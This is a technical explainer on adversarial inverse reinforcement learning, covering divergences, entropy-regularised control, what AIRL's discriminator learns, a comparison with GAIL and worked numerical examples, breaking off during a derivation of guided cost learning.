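# What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning optimises, and how its reward relates to divergences

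## State-action distributions, divergences and entropy-regularised control

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), published by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. It trains two models together: a policy, which chooses actions, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a given choice came from the expert or from the policy. The policy is trained to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert, and part of the discriminator serves as the learned reward. AIRL is useful because people can often demonstrate a task, such as walking or driving, whose reward they would struggle to write down, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

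Researchers agree on the steps of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning but disagree about what those steps optimise. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, derive the algorithm as the minimisation of one particular divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, argue that it is better understood as a non-adversarial method. Much of the disagreement depends on which distributions are compared and in which direction, so this section defines those terms first.

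### Decision problems and their inverse

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps and seeks a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a distribution p₀(s) over starting states, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

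A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert, without the rewards. The inverse problem is to find a reward that explains the demonstrations, but far too many rewards do. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal and so explains anything the expert might do, a degenerate case that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. But Gleave and Toyer note that two rewards can agree on everything in the demonstrations and still lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited.

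### What a policy visits

The state-action distribution of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with early steps counting for more:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The factor 1 − γ makes ρ_π(s,a) sum to one over states and actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave it out and call the result an occupancy measure, so their formulas differ from the ones here by that factor. Summing over actions gives the state distribution ρ_π(s), and the joint distribution factorises as ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s)π(a|s). The expert's distribution, ρ_E, is the same distribution for the expert's policy π_E.

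Arenz and Neumann interpret the discount γ as the probability that an episode continues after each action. An episode then ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so ρ_π is the distribution of the last state-action pair in an episode. With γ = 0.9, an episode lasts ten steps on average.

This distribution carries everything that an ordinary reward needs. For any function h(s,a), the expected discounted sum of h along a trajectory equals the average of h under ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ; Ghasemipour and colleagues work through the identity. Maximising reward is therefore a matter of moving ρ_π towards well-rewarded pairs. The policy can't move it freely, though. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere:

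ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') ρ_π(s',a'), summing over s' and a'

Ho and Ermon use the known result that these constraints describe exactly the attainable state-action distributions, and that each distribution belongs to a single policy, given by π(a|s) = ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_π(s) at any state the policy reaches. Changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the policy reaches later states. A policy can therefore copy the expert's choices almost perfectly in each state and still spend its time in different states from the expert.

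The third object is the distribution over whole trajectories. Its formula multiplies the starting probability by every action probability and every transition probability along the way:

p_π(τ) = p₀(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

### Divergences between two distributions

Most of the divergences in this literature belong to one family. Take a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, called the generator function, and define for an expert distribution p and a policy distribution q

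D_φ(p || q) = Σₓ q(x) φ(p(x)/q(x))

If the distributions are equal, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero. Otherwise convexity keeps the sum from going below zero. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, tabulate the common choices. These are the ones that matter for AIRL:

- Forward KL, KL(expert || policy), has φ(u) = u log u and equals Σ p log(p/q). It averages the log ratio over what the expert does.
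- Reverse KL, KL(policy || expert), has φ(u) = −log u and equals Σ q log(q/p). The average now runs over what the policy does.
- Jensen-Shannon (JS) compares each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and takes the mean: ½KL(p || m) + ½KL(q || m).

(KL stands for Kullback-Leibler. The generator that Nowozin and colleagues print for Jensen-Shannon yields twice the quantity defined here, so it needs halving.)

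Suppose an expert goes left half the time and a policy goes left three times in four. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.144, and the reverse KL is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131. For Jensen-Shannon, the midpoint distribution goes left with probability 0.625. The KL divergences from the expert and the policy to this midpoint are 0.0323 and 0.0354, and their mean is 0.034. The forward and reverse KL are close here because the two distributions are close. They differ more, sometimes without limit, when one distribution puts almost no probability on an action that is likely under the other. Jensen-Shannon is bounded, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives its range as 0 to log 2, about 0.693.

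### Trajectories, pairs and states

"The reverse KL between policy and expert" is still ambiguous, since one can compute it over trajectories, over state-action pairs or over states.

For trajectories, take the log of p_π(τ)/p_E(τ). The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel, leaving a sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_E(aₜ|sₜ). Since step t happens with probability γᵗ, the average is

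KL over trajectories = (1/(1 − γ)) × the average, over s drawn from ρ_π, of KL(π(·|s) || π_E(·|s))

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, obtain the same expression for episodes of fixed length T, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ). For state-action pairs, the factorisation splits the log ratio into two parts:

KL over pairs = KL(ρ_π(s) || ρ_E(s)) + the average, over s drawn from ρ_π, of KL(π(·|s) || π_E(·|s))

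For states only the first term remains.

Suppose the left-right example is the whole environment, with one state, the same choice at every step, and γ = 0.9. The divergence over states is zero because there is only one state. The reverse KL over state-action pairs is 0.131, as before. Over trajectories it is ten times that, 1.308, because an observer of a whole episode sees ten choices on average instead of one.

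The ordering holds for every f-divergence. If we group trajectories by their final state-action pair, the average of p_E(τ)/p_π(τ) over the policy's trajectories in each group is ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a). Because φ is convex, the average of φ over the ratios in a group is at least φ of their average. Summing over the groups shows that the trajectory divergence is at least the pair divergence. Grouping pairs by state shows in the same way that the pair divergence is at least the state divergence. Ke and colleagues prove the first inequality for episodes of fixed length. An algorithm that reduces the trajectory divergence therefore also lowers an upper bound on the pair divergence, but a small pair divergence does not guarantee a small trajectory divergence.

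If the expert follows a policy of the form π_E(a|s), matching its state-action distribution exactly generally matches its trajectory distribution too, because it fixes the policy at every state the expert reaches. Matching only the state distribution is weaker, since Ghasemipour and colleagues note that two different policies can share the same one. Even an exact state-action match can leave the trajectories different if the expert's actions depend on more than the current state. Suppose the expert tosses a coin once per ten-step episode and then goes left at every step or right at every step. A policy that tosses a new coin at each step matches the state-action distribution exactly, because left and right are equally frequent in both cases. But the forward KL between the trajectory distributions is 9 log 2, about 6.2, and the reverse KL is infinite, because the policy produces mixed episodes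 that the expert never would.

### An expert with two habits

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the policy can't match the expert. When it can, all these divergences have the same minimum, as Arenz and Neumann stress. Policies in robotics often can't match the expert, because they typically output a single bell curve over actions and the expert may have two good options.

Ke and colleagues give the example of a driver who steers left or right around a tree with equal probability. In a small version with three actions, suppose the expert goes left or right with probability 0.495 each and straight on, into the tree, with probability 0.01. The learner can choose between only two policies, one that nearly always goes left and one that takes each action with equal probability.

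| Policy (left, straight, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Spread (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

Under forward KL, the spread policy has a much lower divergence than the committed policy, even though it hits the tree a third of the time. The committed policy does worse because it neglects the right-hand route, which the expert takes half the time. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it penalises a policy for missing what the expert does, but only slightly for extra behaviour in between. Reverse KL is mode-seeking and favours the committed policy. It averages over the policy's own choices, so frequent crashes add a lot to the divergence, while ignoring one of the two good routes adds only about log 2.

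Papers disagree about how to classify Jensen-Shannon. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL as mode-covering, which is consistent with the table, while Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with reverse KL as mode-seeking. An experiment by Nowozin and colleagues suggests that it sits between the two. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians, and the best fit had mean 1.01 and standard deviation 1.83 under forward KL, 1.31 and 1.75 under Jensen-Shannon, and 1.58 and 1.63 under reverse KL. The fit narrows only modestly from forward to reverse KL. "Mode-seeking" therefore describes a tendency, whose strength depends on the shape of the expert's distribution and on which policies the learner can represent.

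### Control with an entropy bonus

A policy that maximises reward and nothing else can always settle on one action per state. Real demonstrators vary, and a model that allows no variation gives probability zero to most recordings of people. The standard repair adds a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state is the average of −log π(a|s), and entropy-regularised control maximises

J(π) = the expected sum of γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

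In general, the bonus has a weight, called the temperature. We can't distinguish this weight from the scale of the reward using behaviour alone, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) sets it to 1, as do the formulas here. The bonus covers the randomness of the policy's choices but not of the environment because, as Gleave and Toyer explain, a bonus on the entropy of whole trajectories would also unintentionally reward the agent for picking actions with uncertain outcomes.

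The solution has a closed form in terms of "soft" values. The soft action value is the reward now plus the discounted soft value of wherever the action leads, and the soft state value is a smoothed maximum over actions:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

In a single state the agent has to pick action probabilities m(a) that maximise Σ m(a)[Q(s,a) − log m(a)]. Rearranged, that sum is V(s) − KL(m || exp(Q − V)). The KL term vanishes at exactly one choice, so the best policy is

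π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) = exp A(s,a)

The soft-optimal policy for r is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which gives every action some probability and better actions more. The soft advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) of this policy is therefore log π(a|s).

Any policy π̄ that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward log π̄(a|s). If V = 0 everywhere, then Q(s,a) = log π̄(a|s), and log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = log Σₐ π̄(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so V = 0 is consistent. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp(log π̄) = π̄. Van der Laan and colleagues state this result as a lemma and build their method on it. The result also follows from the objective J(π), which with this reward is the expected sum of γᵗ[log π̄ − log π], or minus the reverse KL from π to π̄ over trajectories. It can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when π = π̄.

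So the inverse problem always has at least one answer: the log of the expert's own policy. It is a slightly disappointing answer, since it restates what the expert does without saying what the expert is after. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "compatible" for rewards whose soft-optimal policy is the expert's, and Cao and colleagues list them all. Pick any function v(s) whatever. There is exactly one compatible reward with v as its soft state value, namely

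r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

Setting v to zero recovers log π_E. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 40 free parameters. Of these, 30 come from the policy, which has three free probabilities per state, and the other 10 are the values of v.

Shaping changes one reward in this family into another by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state (here Φ = −v). Along a trajectory the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no later action can change, so optimal behaviour stays the same. Cao and colleagues credit the idea to Ng and colleagues, who proved the version without entropy in 1999. The soft advantage is also a shaped reward, obtained by shaping r with Φ = V and averaging over the next state. Van der Laan and colleagues show that log π_E and the true reward give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transitions and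 the discount factor don't change. This condition matters when someone wants to reuse the reward.

### What a classifier learns

None of these divergences is directly computable in practice, because the learner has samples from ρ_E and ρ_π and no formula for either. A classifier gets around this. Let D(s,a) be its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert, and train it, on equal numbers of pairs from each side, to maximise

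the average of log D over the expert's pairs + the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this problem for a classifier free to take any value at any point. Each pair (s,a) then contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), separately from all the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the optimum is

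D*(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

The logit of a classifier D is log D − log(1 − D). At the optimum, the denominators of D and 1 − D cancel, and the logit equals the log density ratio log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a). Training a classifier on samples therefore estimates the ratio of two densities without estimating either density. Arenz and Neumann show that unequal class sizes shift the logit by a constant, the log of the ratio of the class sizes.

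In the left-right example, the best classifier outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4 for left and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.667 for right, so the logits are −0.405 and 0.693. Averaging these logits over the expert's choices gives the forward KL, 0.144, and averaging the same logits over the policy's choices gives the negative of the reverse KL, −0.131.

The classifier's best achievable score increases with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between expert and policy. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute D* into the training objective and find that its maximum is −log 4 + 2 JS(ρ_E, ρ_π). In the example, that is −1.386 + 0.068 = −1.319. The lowest achievable average log loss per sample is log 2 − JS, here 0.693 − 0.034 = 0.659. If expert and policy behave identically, no classifier can do better than chance, and this minimum loss is log 2.

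Training a policy against such a classifier does not necessarily minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score measures that divergence, but the policy trains on a reward, and someone has to choose which function of D to use as the reward.

The factorisation of ρ splits the optimal logit in two:

log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a) = [log ρ_E(s) − log ρ_π(s)] + [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

The first bracket compares how often the expert and the policy visit each state, and the second compares the actions they choose there. The learner can compute only one of the four terms exactly, log π(a|s), because π is its own policy. AIRL's discriminator has this term built in.

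## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works and what its discriminator learns

AIRL's discriminator is a classifier of state-action pairs whose formula contains the current policy's own action probabilities. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

D(s,a) = exp f_θ(s,a) / (exp f_θ(s,a) + π(a|s))

Training the discriminator changes only f_θ, usually a neural network with parameters θ. (In their final version f_θ is a reward estimate plus a learned shaping term, a refinement that matters mainly for reusing the reward.) The value of π(a|s) comes straight from the policy. Since 1 − D equals π(a|s) over the same denominator, the denominators cancel in the logit:

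log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s)

A programmer can build the discriminator D from an ordinary classifier by subtracting log π(a|s) from the logit f_θ before the sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability. D is ½ where f_θ equals log π(a|s) and above ½ where f_θ is larger. If exp f_θ is 0.75 for some action and the policy takes that action half the time, D is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

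The construction works only if one can calculate the policy's probabilities. AIRL borrows its training loop from the generative adversarial networks (GANs) of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator can't tell from real data. Gleave and Toyer note that calculating the probability of a given sample from a GAN's generator normally takes much more computation than drawing a sample. A policy directly gives the probability of each action in a given state, but not the probability of reaching that state, so AIRL's formula includes π(a|s) but not ρ_π(s).

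### One round of training

The learner starts with a set of expert trajectories, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Train f_θ by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's pairs and low on the policy's.
3. Set the reward to log D − log(1 − D), which equals f_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s).
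4. Update the policy to increase its expected discounted sum of that reward.

The discriminator is trained as an ordinary classifier. The gradient of log D is (1 − D) times the gradient of f_θ, and the gradient of log(1 − D) is −D times the gradient of f_θ. Each expert pair therefore pushes f_θ up with strength 1 − D, and each policy pair pushes it down with strength D. The two pushes balance when D reaches the optimal classifier D* from the previous section. In practice, the discriminator rarely reaches D* in each round. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training it to completion each round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so they alternated a few discriminator steps with one generator step.

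AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the sum of two rewards that GAN researchers already used. The −log(1 − D) term comes from the original two-player game. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the log D term for early training, when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's samples and −log(1 − D) is almost flat. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) had already added the two in AIRL's predecessor, which classifies whole trajectories.

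With this reward, the policy maximises

the expected sum of γᵗ [f_θ(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

This is the entropy-regularised objective J(π), with −log π as the entropy bonus and f_θ in place of the reward, which is the main reason for calling f_θ a learned reward. If the policy update ran to completion, it would produce the soft-optimal policy for f_θ.

Fu and colleagues allow any policy optimisation method in the last step, and their experiments include two. For simulated robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, with 10,000 steps of experience per update on the larger tasks. For small problems with a table of states they used soft value iteration, which computes the soft-optimal policy directly. The choice matters because the discriminator learned f_θ from the old policy's samples, and a full solution may move the policy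 far from those samples, while a short update keeps it close.

The published experiments also depart from the derivation in two ways. Fu and colleagues found that a reward could lose the signal it had given to earlier policies, so they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds as additional negative examples. They also report using an entropy weight of 0.1 on three of the robot tasks, instead of the derivation's 1.

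### The comparison with GAIL

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between the same two kinds of update, but its classifier is an ordinary network without a policy term. Their paper reverses the labels, so D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and the policy minimises log D. With the labels used here, that amounts to a reward of −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon show that the method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ρ_π and ρ_E, minus a weight λ times the policy's entropy. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is twice the one defined earlier. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still gives the same objective for GAIL. In the original experiments, λ was zero on every task except a reaching task for a simulated arm.

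*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) writes both rewards as functions of the logit ℓ. AIRL's reward is ℓ itself, and GAIL's is log(1 + exp ℓ). If the expert and the policy visit a pair equally often, AIRL's reward is 0 and GAIL's is log 2, about 0.693. AIRL's reward is negative for pairs that the policy visits more often than the expert does, while GAIL's is always positive. Under GAIL, a policy can therefore also increase its total reward by making episodes last longer, if the environment allows it. AIRL's reward also separates bad actions more sharply. When D falls from 0.01 to 0.001, AIRL's reward falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while GAIL's falls only from 0.010 to 0.001.

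At the end of successful training, the discriminators in both GAIL and AIRL output 0.5 for every state-action pair. Fu and colleagues argue that this makes GAIL's discriminator useless as a reward. AIRL represents the logit as the sum of f_θ and −log π, so f_θ still equals log π when the logit is zero. Adding log π(a|s) to the logit of a fully trained GAIL classifier would give the same function. For a fixed policy and a sufficiently flexible network, the two methods have the same optimal discriminator, D*.

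The two discriminators differ once the policy changes, because AIRL's contains π and changes with it, even before anyone retrains f_θ, while GAIL's stays the same. This difference had little effect on imitation in Fu and colleagues' benchmarks, which gave each method 50 demonstrations. On a simulated four-legged "ant", AIRL averaged 1,239 and GAIL 1,359, while on a two-legged running robot AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643.

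### The optimal learned function for a fixed policy

Now hold the policy fixed and let the discriminator train to its optimum, with no restriction on f_θ and with equal numbers of expert and policy samples. The optimal logit is log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a), as for any classifier. AIRL's logit is f_θ − log π. Setting them equal and solving for f_θ gives

f\*(s,a) = log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a) + log π(a|s)

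The policy's distribution factorises as ρ_π(s)π(a|s), so the two log π(a|s) terms cancel:

f\*(s,a) = log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s)

Factorising the expert's distribution in the same way gives the most useful form:

f\*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

The first term, log π_E(a|s), is the reward from the previous section that restates the expert's policy. It does not depend on the learner's policy.

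The second term, log[ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)], compares how often the expert and the policy visit the state. It is positive in states that the policy visits less often than the expert does, and negative in states that it visits more often. Since the term has the same value for every action in a state, it can't favour one action over another there. It can still change behaviour, because the policy receives a bonus on reaching a state that it visits less often than the expert. The term also depends on the learner, so the optimal f_θ changes whenever the policy's state visitation frequencies change.

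The second term is zero in every state only if the two state distributions are identical. Both distributions sum to one, so a constant ratio between them must be 1. This rules out a nonzero constant term, which would be harmless in a task that never ends. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) splits the log density ratio into the same policy and state parts and learns a separate function for the state ratio. AIRL's basic discriminator has no separate function for the state ratio, so the ratio becomes part of f_θ.

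In the left-right example there is only one state, so the state ratio is always 1 and f\* is log 0.5 for both actions, even though the policy goes left three times in four. Adding the log of the policy's probability to the logits found earlier gives the same value: −0.405 + log 0.75 = −0.693 for left, and 0.693 + log 0.25 = −0.693 for right. In a problem with one state, an optimal AIRL discriminator recovers log π_E in the first round, whatever the policy. In longer problems, early choices affect which states come later, and the state ratio usually differs from 1 until the policy matches the expert.

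Fu and colleagues derive what f_θ learns only for the end of training, when π equals π_E. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, so exp f_θ = π_E(a|s) and f_θ is the log of the expert's policy. They identify this with the soft advantage A(s,a) of the expert's reward, which is correct if the expert is soft-optimal. Gleave and Toyer caution that f_θ is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage earlier in training. The exponential of a soft advantage is a policy, so it sums to 1 over the actions in each state, but the exponential of f\* sums to ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s). With a fully trained discriminator, f_θ is therefore a soft advantage exactly when the state distributions match.

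Papers write this optimum in different ways, and one of them contains a slip. Arenz and Neumann have the log density ratio plus the log of the policy that produced the samples, which is the first line of the derivation above. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, start from the same optimal discriminator but print the result without the logarithm:

f_θ(s,a) = [ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)] π(a|s)

Their starting equation implies that the right-hand side equals exp f_θ, not f_θ as printed. The printed version would make the learned function π_E at convergence instead of log π_E. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion that a fully trained f_θ depends on the current policy and so can't be a stationary reward. But the dependence is narrower than their formula suggests, because the policy's action probabilities in the given state cancel and only its state distribution remains.

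Finn and colleagues' trajectory-level discriminator avoids even this dependence because it includes the probability of the whole trajectory, so the learned part does not need to represent anything about the policy.

The result also depends on three conditions. First, the policy must give every action some probability. If π(a|s) is zero, AIRL's formula outputs D = 1 for any finite f_θ, so training can't determine f_θ at that state-action pair. Second, the expert must visit every state that the policy visits. Where it doesn't, the optimal f_θ is minus infinity, which a real network can only approach. Third, the negative examples must all come from the current policy for π(a|s) to cancel. If they come from a mixture of recent policies while the formula contains only the current one, f\* uses the mixture's state distribution and gains an extra term, log π(a|s) − log π_mix(a|s), where π_mix is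 the mixture's overall probability of taking the action in that state.

### The fork example

We use a small decision problem to illustrate these quantities and to test each account of what AIRL optimises. Each episode starts in state s0, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Both A and B are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there for good, and each has only one action. The discount factor γ is 2/3. The expert picks a with probability 0.75, and the learner's current policy picks it with probability 0.5.

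The agent is in s0 only at the first step, so s0 has weight 1 − γ = 1/3 in the state distribution of any policy. The remaining 2/3 goes to A and B, in proportion to how often the policy picks a and b. For the expert, A has weight 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 and B has 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167. For the learner, A and B have 0.333 each. The rest follows from the formulas above:

| State and action | ρ_E | ρ_π | Optimal D | Logit (policy's reward) | f\* |
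|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, action a | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.600 | 0.405 | log 0.75 = −0.288 |
| s0, action b | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.693 | log 0.25 = −1.386 |
| A, only action | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.405 | log 1.5 = 0.405 |
| B, only action | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.693 | log 0.5 = −0.693 |

In s0 the expert and the policy have the same state weight, so the log of the state ratio is zero and f\* is the log of the expert's policy. A and B each have only one action, so the expert's log probability is zero and f\* is the log of the state ratio. At A this is 0.405, and a log probability can't be positive, so f\* is not a soft advantage here.

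The discriminator in effect counts the same discrepancy twice. The learner differs from the expert only in the choice between a and b, but that choice affects both the action probabilities at s0 and the time spent in A and B. The policy earns 0.405 for choosing a and another 0.405 at every step in A, even though no choice remains there.

If the policy's probability of choosing a rises to 0.75, the policy matches the expert, and the optimal f_θ at A and B becomes 0. If the probability rises further, to 0.9, the signs reverse, and f\* is log(0.75/0.9) = −0.182 at A and log(0.25/0.1) = 0.916 at B. The two values at s0 stay at log 0.75 and log 0.25 throughout. State A has gone from looking rewarding to looking slightly bad, although neither the task nor the expert has changed.

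If the policy changes and the discriminator isn't retrained, its comparison of actions stays up to date but its comparison of states does not. In the example, if the policy moves to 0.75 and f\* keeps its values from the table, the discriminator outputs 0.75/(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.5 for action a at s0. This is correct because the formula uses the new value of π(a|s). At A it still outputs 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6, when the right answer is also 0.5, and only new samples can correct this error.

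The example differs from common practice by treating A and B as ordinary states that the agent keeps visiting and the discriminator keeps training on. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's loss normally uses only the part of a trajectory before it enters an absorbing state, so the discriminator can't learn a reward for absorbing states. In the fork, that would leave s0 as the only state in the training data. The optimal f_θ would immediately be log π_E, and its values at A and B would be arbitrary. A longer problem would produce the same state ratios without absorbing states, but would need more arithmetic.

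### One procedure with three possible objectives

AIRL's steps are now fully specified, but it is still unclear what they optimise, because each part of the procedure suggests a different objective.

AIRL's discriminator trains on the same loss as GAIL's, so someone who starts from that loss would conclude that AIRL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.034 in the fork.

With an optimal discriminator, however, the policy's average reward over its own state-action pairs is the negative of the reverse KL (−0.144 in the fork). Chirra and colleagues list AIRL under reverse KL for this reason.

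Fitting the learned function f_θ can also be read as pursuing a third objective, finding the reward that best explains the demonstrations, because the policy maximises f_θ plus entropy just as an expert in entropy-regularised control maximises a true reward plus entropy. Fu and colleagues justify the algorithm this way, as maximum-likelihood estimation, which corresponds to minimising forward KL over trajectories. Ni and colleagues classify it the same way but add that its gradient is biased.

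During the policy update, AIRL's discriminator changes with the policy, whereas a standard adversarial method keeps the discriminator fixed while the generator improves against it. Arenz and Neumann observe that the resulting policy objective does not match any known adversarial objective.

If the policy matches the expert's, all these divergences are zero and f_θ equals log π_E under every account, so that outcome doesn't distinguish between the accounts. They differ in their predictions for training before that point and for cases where the policy can never match the expert's.

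## The view that it maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations

Fu and colleagues offered a proof that AIRL finds the maximum-likelihood reward, the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. They adapted it from an earlier proof about whole trajectories, but two later groups found that the adaptation fails. The claim is still partly right, because under a precise condition the discriminator's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the likelihood. But a discriminator trained to completion can go well past the reward that maximises the likelihood.

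### Fitting a reward by likelihood

The likelihood comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart introduced. Gleave and Toyer derive it from a matching problem. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state-action pair, such as speed or distance from the kerb. Any policy with the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert then earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights. Many policies may match these totals, so the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices. The usual argument for this choice is that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. A second, game-theoretic argument is that if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

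The standard way to solve such a constrained problem is to attach a multiplier to each feature. These multipliers are the reward weights, and the chosen policy is soft-optimal for the resulting reward. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations gives the same solution, and this approach also works when the reward is a neural network with no fixed list of features.

Let π_θ be the soft-optimal policy for a reward r_θ, and let ρ_θ be its state-action distribution. Write E_E, E_π and E_θ for averages over ρ_E, ρ_π and ρ_θ. The objective is the average log probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to the expert's actions:

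L(θ) = E_E[log π_θ(a|s)]

The forward KL over trajectories, KL(expert || π_θ), equals a constant minus L(θ)/(1 − γ), because the starting and transition probabilities cancel as they did for the reverse KL. Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising this forward KL.

To find the gradient, substitute the formula for the soft-optimal policy:

log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + γE[V_θ(s')] − V_θ(s)

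Now average over the expert's pairs. Every visit to a state is either a start or the result of an earlier action, so the value terms cancel except at the start. This leaves the form that Arenz and Neumann give:

L(θ) = E_E[r_θ(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V_θ(s₀)]

The derivative of the soft value V is the average of the derivatives of Q under π_θ. Applying this rule at every step along the trajectory turns the derivative of V_θ(s₀) into the expected discounted sum of ∇r_θ under the soft-optimal policy. The result is

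∇L(θ) = E_E[∇r_θ] − E_θ[∇r_θ]

If the reward is a table with one free value for each state-action pair, the gradient for a pair is ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_θ(s,a). Gradient ascent raises the reward where the expert spends more time than the soft-optimal policy and lowers it where the expert spends less. L(θ) is concave in such a table, because V_θ(s₀) is the maximum, over policies, of expressions linear in the reward. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, and the gradient is zero only when ρ_θ equals ρ_E.

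The second average is computationally demanding because it requires samples from the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Every change to the reward therefore means solving a new reinforcement learning problem.

### Guided cost learning and its adversarial form

If the environment is deterministic and the starting state fixed, the soft-optimal policy has a simple trajectory distribution. Each feasible trajectory has probability

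p_θ(τ) = exp R_θ(τ) / Z

where R_θ(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp R_θ over all feasible trajectories. Finn and colleagues note that early applications computed Z exactly by dynamic programming, which is practical only in small discrete problems with known dynamics.

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, estimates Z by importance sampling. It draws trajectories from a separate policy q and averages exp R_θ(τ)/q(τ). The estimate is most reliable when q resembles p_θ, so the algorithm alternates between improving the reward and training q to reduce KL(q || p_θ), which amounts to maximising reward plus entropy. If q misses some high-reward trajectories, the estimate of Z can vary wildly. To prevent this, the algorithm draws half of its samples from the demonstrations. Weighting the mixed samples correctly requires the probability density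 of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so guided cost learning uses a rough estimate, such as the current model p_θ.

With p_θ in this role, Finn and colleagues could rewrite the algorithm as a GAN. Their discriminator classifies whole trajectories:

D(τ) = (exp R_θ(τ)/Z) / (exp R_θ(τ)/Z + q(τ))

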